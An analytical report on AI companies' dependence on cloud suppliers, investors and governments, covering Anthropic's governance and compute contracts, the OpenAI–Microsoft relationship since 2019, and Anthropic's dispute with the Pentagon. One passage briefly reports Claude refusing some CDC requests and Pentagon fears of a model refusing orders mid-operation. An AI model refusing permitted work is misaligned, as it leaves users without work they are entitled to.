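Cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models. Their customers can buy access to Claude through an existing cloud account, and the cloud company sends the bill, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Most of that increase had happened by 2025, when Amazon and Google alone accounted for 47 per cent, according to 24 Chasa.

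Anthropic wouldn't necessarily lose all of this revenue if the three cloud companies stopped selling its models, since some customers would buy directly. The companies would also have to act together, and they compete with each other. But one of them could harm Anthropic on its own without ending any contract. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns that cloud companies might favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity. FTC staff had already listed steering customers towards a cloud's own models as a question for further study in a blog post about the 2025 report.

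Anthropic also tells investors that its cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, and that moving work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming". Its computing costs are largely fixed while its revenue depends on use, so slow growth could leave it short of cash or even in default. A prospectus has to list what could go wrong, so these warnings identify risks without showing how likely they are. In a warning that bears directly on safety, Anthropic says it verifies customers more thoroughly in some sales channels than in others, which may limit its ability to keep out people who would misuse its models. If verification is weaker in the cloud channels, selling through them makes it harder for Anthropic to enforce restrictions on use.

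Investors seem to have less leverage than suppliers, at least for now. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and may invest up to $15 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion tied to performance targets. If those targets depend on sales, withholding a model could cost Anthropic some of Google's money. But the remaining Amazon and Google investments together equal only about a quarter of what Anthropic held in June. More money also may not buy more computing capacity, as Anthropic says that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes advanced chips, has sometimes been unable to meet demand.

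### Who can vote

Bloomberg calculated that Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9 per cent in Anthropic, counting shares that could be issued under existing rights. Amazon also holds notes that could convert into another 11 per cent. Its agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12 per cent, but Amazon can waive the cap, so the cap gives Anthropic little protection. Google's stake is at least 6.6 per cent, and it can also waive its cap of 14.99 per cent.

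Anthropic is better protected by its share classes, which separate ownership from votes.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary investors | One vote per share, 49.9% of ordinary votes in total |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | A single share with 50.1% of ordinary votes |
| N | Amazon, Google and a public benefit fund | None on ordinary matters; shares become Class A when sold |
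| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees, largely in proportion to shares they pledge to charity | Votes on special matters |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can decide any ordinary shareholder vote. Even if Amazon sold all its shares to a friendly buyer, that buyer would only join the Class A holders, who can't outvote the founders. The trust is separate and, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, should have five independent trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They choose most of the board but don't manage the company.

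According to thezvi, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Both groups are inside the company, so this gives Amazon and Google no power of their own over it. But if the founders and employees wanted to give in to a cloud company, the trustees might not be able to stop them.

Anthropic argues that the structure lets it balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose. In a draft of the prospectus, it called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned investors that the structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). A company that wants to be able to withhold a profitable model needs a structure like this, since its shareholders might otherwise replace the people who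 withheld it.

One objection is that the structure protects the founders' judgment, whether it is good or bad. Thezvi expects them to run Anthropic indefinitely, and thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Investors also sometimes push for more caution, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Meta resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue. Founders who don't have to listen to investors can also ignore pressure to be more careful.

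### What the suppliers would lose

Amazon and Google would harm themselves by harming Anthropic. Reuters reported in the autumn that some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. At that price, Amazon's 9 per cent stake is worth $135 billion, and a dispute that cut Anthropic's value by a fifth would cost Amazon $27 billion on paper. By comparison, Amazon's minimum income from Anthropic averages $11 billion a year. Amazon and Google would also lose fees on Claude sales, and some of their customers might move to a rival cloud to keep using Claude.

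They would also lose some technical help. Anthropic works with Amazon on the design of its AI chips, and in at least one partnership that FTC staff studied, a participant estimated that such work had improved the chips' performance relative to their price. One cloud company saw its partnership as a way to ensure that a major developer didn't train its models only on a competitor's chips. The relationship is therefore more like the one between a parts maker and a carmaker than the one between a charity and a foundation.

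SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and rents out data centres that it doesn't yet need for its own models. The main thing it could lose is the rent. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reports that one unnamed customer provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than half of SpaceX's revenue comes from renting computing capacity to the two companies.

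That looks like heavy dependence, but SpaceX has told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that it isn't. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a June letter in which SpaceX's lawyers argued that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers because of the shortage. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence, because it would have had to make public any contract on which it substantially depended. The argument is still plausible. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, probably from December 2026. If SpaceX ended the agreements and needed two months to find new tenants, it would lose $6.2 billion. If the new tenants paid 20 per cent more than Anthropic, SpaceX would recover the loss in ten months.

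The same shortage would make it harder for Anthropic to find a replacement, so it strengthens SpaceX's position in two ways. A glut would reverse both effects. The balance of power between a developer and its compute provider may therefore change with the price of capacity, even if neither company does anything.

### Can a supplier withdraw capacity over conduct?

In May 2026, after SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic with compute, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right "to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the condition was not in the press release, and Euronews (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed whether it was in the contract. SpaceX has not published the agreements. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) assumed that Musk would decide what counts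 as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

The clause that Anthropic quotes in its prospectus lets either party cancel each agreement on 90 days' written notice, whatever the other's conduct, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027. SpaceX's lawyers described the right in the original agreement as one that either side could use "without adverse contractual consequences". SpaceX could therefore take back the capacity because of something Anthropic had done, because it wanted the chips for its own models, or for no stated reason. This right is broader than the one Musk claimed, but a cancellation can't take effect before April 2027. To withdraw capacity sooner, SpaceX would need another clause, such as the one Musk described.

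Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short notice so that it could reclaim the capacity if its own needs grew. The two companies later moved the earliest date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027 and more than doubled the monthly payment.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested that SpaceX could also use the exit clause to raise prices if capacity became scarce. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), he argued that SpaceX could end the agreements and offer new ones at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He assumed that newly elected Democratic governors would slow data centre construction. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX's income would fall if computing became plentiful and cheap.

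A supplier that could triple its price by threatening to leave could use the same threat to make demands about safety. It might demand more restrictions than the developer wants, if it feared harm from the developer's models. Ninety days is a short time to replace so much capacity. SpaceX rents out Nvidia chips, which other clouds also have, so Anthropic would have less software to rewrite than if it left Amazon or Google, but it would still have to find the chips. Anthropic will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, more than three times the monthly average of its minimum payments to Amazon, so the supplier that can leave most easily may also be one of the largest.

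It is unclear whether Google, Amazon or Microsoft could withdraw capacity because of Anthropic's conduct. The public information about their contracts with Anthropic mostly covers the payments that Anthropic can't avoid, and a contract that the customer can't cancel may still let the supplier stop in some circumstances. Cloud companies' standard terms usually let them suspend customers who break their acceptable-use rules, but a customer this large will have negotiated its own terms. If the contracts with Anthropic bind the suppliers as firmly as they bind Anthropic, a supplier that cut off capacity over a safety decision would be in breach and could owe damages. Anthropic has no such protection against SpaceX once the initial periods end, though it would also be free to leave.

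## OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI has renegotiated how much it depends on Microsoft several times since 2019. At first it could run its models only on Microsoft's cloud, but since April 2026 it has been able to sell its products through any cloud. In between, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days. These episodes are evidence of what OpenAI could refuse and who inside it had the power to do so.

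### Elon Musk as the first patron

Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory in December 2015 with Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. He put $38 million into its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By 2017 the founders thought they needed far more money for computers than donors would give, and discussed creating a for-profit company. Altman testified that Musk first demanded 90 per cent of it and later insisted on a majority, according to DW. Altman had an interest in saying this, since Musk was suing him, but emails from the time also show that control was the obstacle. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his terms could leave him with absolute control of AGI.

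OpenAI says that Musk withheld money during these talks and that another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries in the meantime. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, to compete with Google. The other founders refused, and he left the board in February 2018, according to Infobae's *Musk retira demanda contra Apple por ChatGPT, pero sigue contra OpenAI* (2026).

The founders turned Musk down with no one to replace him. Musk had told them in an email that OpenAI could not succeed without investment from a large technology company. When a judge asked Sutskever in 2026 whether that was true, he replied, "It's the difference between an ant and a cat" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). The founders still needed a patron, but they wanted one that would leave them in charge.

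Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and later added Microsoft, accusing it of helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict, and Fortune (2026) reports that the claim against Microsoft failed too. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* points out that the jury never had to decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether Microsoft had helped. The trial made public testimony from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and a good deal of the company's correspondence.

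### The 2019 terms

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns. OpenAI could use only Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and Microsoft became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. In 2020 Microsoft also got an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that year. Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI.

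The agreement also contained a provision later known as the AGI clause. OpenAI licensed only its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had built such a system. Microsoft had no vote on that board, which could therefore deny it access to what might be OpenAI's most valuable technology.

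This right was meant to keep AGI out of commercial hands, but its strength depended on how AGI was defined. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the two companies' 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI could then no longer cut Microsoft off until it was able to pay Microsoft in full, so the clause worked more like a repayment condition.

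Microsoft also came to depend on OpenAI. According to emails reported by Windows Central, Microsoft worried early on that OpenAI might leave for Amazon and disparage Azure. In April 2022, while Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up the more valuable company.) Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. It gave OpenAI computers that its own AI teams wanted, and took on "a massive dependency", according to GeekWire. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested.

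When that investment became public, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI would effectively have to hand control to Microsoft until it had earned enough to repay the investment. Nadella told the court that Microsoft had broad access to OpenAI's technology but no operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026). Altman's dismissal ten months after the investment became public supports Nadella's claim that Microsoft lacked control, at least formally.

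### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release or their use in a product. Microsoft (2023) described the process in a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review. Their staff then prepared detailed records of how they had tested the model and reduced its risks. Several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. Microsoft also ran its own safety review on each product.

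OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing it and making it safer before release. During that time Microsoft tried out an early version on users in India without the joint board's approval.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times. Microsoft at first said that it had not used GPT-4 in India. After looking into it further, the company said that it had found a small test that mixed in results from an early version of the model. The joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

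Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Fortune (2023) found a November 2022 complaint on Microsoft's support forum from a user in India, who said a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him he was "irrelevant and doomed". The complaint may be unrelated to GPT-4, because Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature with earlier models in India since late 2020. Windows Central relays a report that Altman did not mention the GPT-4 test to OpenAI's directors while he was with them. OpenAI's lead lawyer disputed the allegations.

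The joint board had a recognised right to review the model, but Microsoft could act alone because it had a copy of the model, its own data centres and a search engine with many users. In Elias's study of wartime allies, clients had the least chance of stopping a patron that could act alone. Microsoft did not override a refusal, because it had not asked anyone for approval. The later approval suggests that OpenAI's managers may not have minded much. Even so, OpenAI could not fully control how cautiously its unreleased model reached the public. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine that ran on GPT-4, about five weeks before OpenAI announced the model.

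### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two were Altman himself and Brockman, who resigned as president that evening. The board had the right to do this. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but Nadella had no warning, and he testified that somebody should have called him.

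On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft almost immediately began planning how it could take in OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff. On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's office to negotiate, but the talks failed, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Around midnight in California, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

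On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever signed too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Parameter reports from the trial that he had told the other directors Altman's conduct was "not conducive" to developing safe AI.

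On Tuesday Altman and Microsoft's executives exchanged texts about who should sit on a new board. GeekWire published the texts with the names restored. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, was too risky. Altman defended a board of Summers, Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo as necessary for a settlement and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under those three directors.

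Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

### Who made the board give way

Microsoft gave OpenAI's employees another place to work, under the same leaders and on Microsoft's computers. Because Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models, they would not have to start again. Microsoft does not seem to have threatened to cut off computing capacity or money, though it could have. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. He also expected others to follow them out of OpenAI.

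The order of events suggests that the employees mattered most. The directors held out against investors all weekend, and they still had a chief executive when Nadella hired Altman. They gave in only after nine-tenths of the staff had threatened to leave. If Altman and Brockman alone had gone to Microsoft, the board could probably have carried on under Shear.

The letter would have been easier to resist without Microsoft's offer. Seven hundred people can't quickly find a new employer with enough chips to train large models, and the board could have waited for some of them to change their minds. The offer also weakened the option of letting the company fail, which only a nonprofit board would consider. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Once Microsoft was ready to hire everyone, letting OpenAI fail would have moved the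 same people and models into an ordinary company with no nonprofit above it.

Investors had the least direct power. They had no votes on the nonprofit board, and OpenAI had warned them in writing that they might never make a profit. But they did affect what employees stood to lose. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Some employees surely signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board, so money can't have been the only motive.

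In November 2023, OpenAI's board, the body meant to protect the mission, gave in, which was a clear defeat for its autonomy. Most of the staff wanted the same thing as Microsoft, and the company's managers and employees got what they wanted with Microsoft's help. It would therefore be misleading to say that OpenAI as a whole gave in to Microsoft.

Microsoft's influence over the new board is harder to judge. Musk's lawyers used the texts to argue that Microsoft shaped the board without having any formal role. Greene and Gordon did not join, but nobody has shown that they would have joined otherwise, and Summers did join despite Smith's doubts. Nadella said Altman had started the discussion and the board could have ignored his suggestions. One of the people he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, became a director in 2024. When asked why nobody he suggested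 had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem.

The dismissal was also not strictly a safety decision. The directors were not trying to delay or restrict a particular model, and Shear said they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. However, Sutskever's testimony suggests that safety was part of his reasoning.

### New suppliers and a surrendered seat

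After the crisis Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024. *Big Tech-Small AI Partnerships* (Groza and Oudin, 2024) notes that the partnership originally included no governance rights, so giving up the seat returned Microsoft to its earlier position. By the time Microsoft left the board, competition authorities in Britain, the European Union and the United States were examining the partnership. Microsoft could learn little from the seat that it couldn't learn through its other ties to OpenAI, and the seat gave regulators a reason to treat the two companies as one.

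OpenAI's need for computing capacity changed the relationship more. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, that need outgrew what Microsoft could provide, and OpenAI made agreements with Microsoft's competitors. In June 2024 it began using capacity from Oracle, with Microsoft's consent. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project with Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. Microsoft said the same day that its exclusivity over new capacity had become a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could get capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it.

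Microsoft may not have minded losing some of this business. Building for OpenAI used chips and money that Microsoft could use for its own products, and if OpenAI's growth stalled, the other suppliers would be left with the empty data centres. The early loosening is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI could defy Microsoft.

### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI next wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit, and to remove the limit on investors' returns. It needed Microsoft's consent quickly, because SoftBank could reduce a large investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. The negotiations took almost a year and were often hostile. OpenAI announced the result on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and a further agreement in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The table shows the main concessions.

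| | What OpenAI gave up | What Microsoft gave up |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Its right to declare AGI without outside verification; licences to models built after AGI, through 2032; $250 billion for more Azure services | Its right of first refusal on computing capacity; any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware |
| April 2026 | The chance that AGI would end its payments to Microsoft; its share of Microsoft's revenue from selling its models | Its exclusive licence; exclusive rights to sell some OpenAI products on its cloud; an unlimited share of OpenAI's revenue |

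The first deal gave Microsoft about 27 per cent of the new corporation, worth around $135 billion, with no limit on what it could earn. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with others, which made it less dependent on OpenAI. OpenAI got its new structure and could buy computing capacity from anyone, but it had promised Microsoft $250 billion of business.

### Safety powers and two attorneys general

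OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because they supervise charities and the nonprofit's assets were at stake. This gave two public officials leverage over OpenAI that had nothing to do with computing or money. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI agreed to in return:

- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the corporation and can remove them.
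- On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit can demand precautions, including a halt to a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's.

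The committee already had most of these powers, so the main change was that somebody outside OpenAI could now enforce them. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent, and Microsoft can't get the attorney general to overlook a breach by offering cheaper computing. By the standards for a rule that protects a client, this agreement is much stronger than DeepMind's with Google.

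The weak point is that the directors who would have to stop a profitable release were also running the company that needed the profit. When Taylor testified in May 2026, the boards of the nonprofit and the corporation had the same members apart from Kolter. The agreement required that, within a year, at least one more director sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but it does not need the attorney general's approval.

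Critics thought the nonprofit had lost too much. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, listed the nonprofit's governance of AGI itself as lost. Among the safeguards it listed as surviving were a mostly independent board and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project, and assist it, if that project came close to AGI first.

Microsoft's licence could also make a halt by OpenAI's committee less effective. The licence covers models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the companies haven't published the full terms. If the committee stopped a model that Microsoft already had, it is unclear whether Microsoft would have to stop as well. The test in India is a reason to settle this in advance.

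### The end of exclusivity

Under the October agreement, Microsoft's cloud remained the only one through which developers could build OpenAI's models into their own software. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to a $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud. Amazon was also to sell Frontier, an OpenAI product for businesses that use AI agents (Index.vn). Microsoft thought this might break its contract with OpenAI. It considered suing, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Altman and Nadella personally negotiated new terms.

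OpenAI's push to sell on Amazon's cloud is the clearest case of it acting against Microsoft's wishes. Microsoft had a contract and could credibly threaten to sue, but OpenAI still got to sell there. In exchange, it gave up what remained of the AGI clause. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

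By April, the AGI clause was weaker than some coverage suggested. Microsoft's licence to models and products already ran through 2032, whether or not OpenAI reached AGI. But a finding of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue, so the deal mostly made Microsoft's income more secure. Although OpenAI had never used the clause, it could still bargain with it because Microsoft feared that OpenAI might use it.

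Under the new terms, OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, reportedly 20 per cent, including revenue from sales on other clouds. The payments are capped at a total of $38 billion, according to The Information. At 20 per cent, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion in revenue. Microsoft would then lose no revenue share if OpenAI withheld a model, although it would still lose as a shareholder and probably as a seller of cloud services. OpenAI's products must still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. This requirement restricts staged releases much as a parity requirement does.

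The two companies are still closely tied. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was about $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, or nearly 11 per cent of its total, Ámbito reports. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to roughly 24 per cent by then, according to appgefahren's *Microsoft*. Microsoft now depends on OpenAI as a customer as well as a supplier of models, so a quarrel would be expensive for both.

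The rest of Musk's lawsuit could still affect the partnership. Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft harmed competition through the exclusive licence, the exclusive supply of computing capacity and limits on investing in OpenAI's rivals. According to Mondaq, the judge doubted these claims because competition in AI is so fierce, but she did not dismiss them and appointed a mediator in July 2026.

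### What explains the change

OpenAI gained autonomy mostly because it had alternative suppliers. Microsoft made its largest concessions when OpenAI had other companies ready to provide capacity or money (Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025, and Amazon in 2026). OpenAI could attract them because it had valuable products, which Microsoft's early money had made possible. Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI also helped, because suing OpenAI would have risked an investment worth $135 billion and a very large cloud customer.

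The rules meant to protect OpenAI did less than the people who wrote them probably hoped. The nonprofit board's right to dismiss the chief executive failed the first time the board used it against the wishes of the staff and the main patron. OpenAI used the AGI clause as a bargaining chip and gave it up for the freedom to sell more widely.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used its greater independence from Microsoft to make a safety decision that Microsoft opposed. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for months in 2022, when it depended on Microsoft for nearly everything, and in July 2025 it delayed a model whose weights anyone could download to run more safety tests. Microsoft isn't known to have objected to either delay, so by the test used for the four charities, we can't tell from them whether OpenAI could have refused Microsoft. The Safety and Security Committee may have stopped something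 in private. In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential.

OpenAI mostly won the freedom to buy more computing capacity and sell more products. That could make it easier for OpenAI to withhold a model over Microsoft's objections, since Microsoft can no longer cut off all of its computing. But OpenAI has committed to pay large new sums for that capacity, and Amazon now has its own reasons to want the next model released.

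## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to drop safety limits, which Microsoft is not known to have done to OpenAI. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets with no human involved. The government then barred Anthropic from federal work and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

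### The ultimatum

Much of the detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies largely on undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it had always ruled out the two disputed uses. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

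The Pentagon first asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions in autumn 2025. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", which extended the demand to other developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March.

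On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

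Amodei (2026) refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Fortune reports that Anthropic complained the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either limit.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and the ban on contractors. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

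Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence of autonomy by the test used for the four charities. Anthropic had set its limits before it knew that the Pentagon objected. The Pentagon made its wish clear and backed it with a threat, and Anthropic refused. But the Pentagon got part of what it wanted, because Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the talks.

### The Pentagon's case

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If that was true, the limits would have ruled out little that it planned to do. But a limit can matter even to a buyer that doesn't plan to cross it, because someone has to decide what it covers. For example, analysts who searched phone records for a foreign agent's American contacts might call the search counterintelligence,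 while their supplier might call it mass surveillance.

The Pentagon thought a company should not make this decision. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter its technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. A commander with minutes to respond to an attack could hardly make such a call.

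The Pentagon also feared that a model might refuse an order during an operation. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. An Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

Neither incident is strong evidence that Claude would fail in combat. The CDC was using the commercial model rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. Still, developers train all models like Claude to decline some requests, and nobody can list in advance everything a model will decline. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, which reduces the risk of an unexpected refusal but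 can't remove it.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that both uses were unsafe, for different reasons. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but said that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability, but it had not accepted. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out the surveillance that worried him.

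Anthropic also claimed a seller's ordinary right to set terms. It said the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and it repeatedly offered to help with the change.

The argument about weapons is easier to defend than the one about surveillance, because a manufacturer often knows better than its customer where its product fails. The argument about surveillance is partly a view of what the law ought to be, and the Pentagon could reply that Congress should decide that. But a company doesn't need a democratic mandate to decline a sale. The Pentagon's case justifies buying from someone else much better than it justifies punishing Anthropic for refusing.

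Anthropic could not have enforced either limit by itself. Once the Pentagon had a model, the company could not see the department's prompts, change the model or switch it off. The Pentagon could probably have signed the contract and broken it without Anthropic finding out. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Pentagon already had most of the real authority over how it used Claude and was demanding the formal authority as well.

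### Pressure through other customers

The contract was too small to make Anthropic comply. It was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while Anthropic's total revenue was about $16 billion in the first half of 2026, judging by its sales through the three big clouds. According to Amodei, Anthropic had also already given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so it was unlikely to abandon its limits for $100 million a year.

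Hegseth threatened much more when he announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic depends on them for computing capacity and many of its sales. Read literally, the order made each of them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The table uses $3 billion as an example and compares it with twice the revenue for the first half of the year. The figure for agencies comes from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

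| What the government could take away | Yearly value to Anthropic | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement | At most $100 million | About 0.3% |
| All contracts with government agencies | Not given | Less than 1% |
| Business with defence contractors and related customers | $3 billion (illustrative) | About 9% |

These are rough estimates. Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high figure for its losses. The prospectus dates from after the ban, so agencies may once have brought in a larger share of revenue. Even so, the order to contractors multiplied what Anthropic could lose by about 30. If the order had also cut Anthropic off from its cloud services, the company might not have survived.

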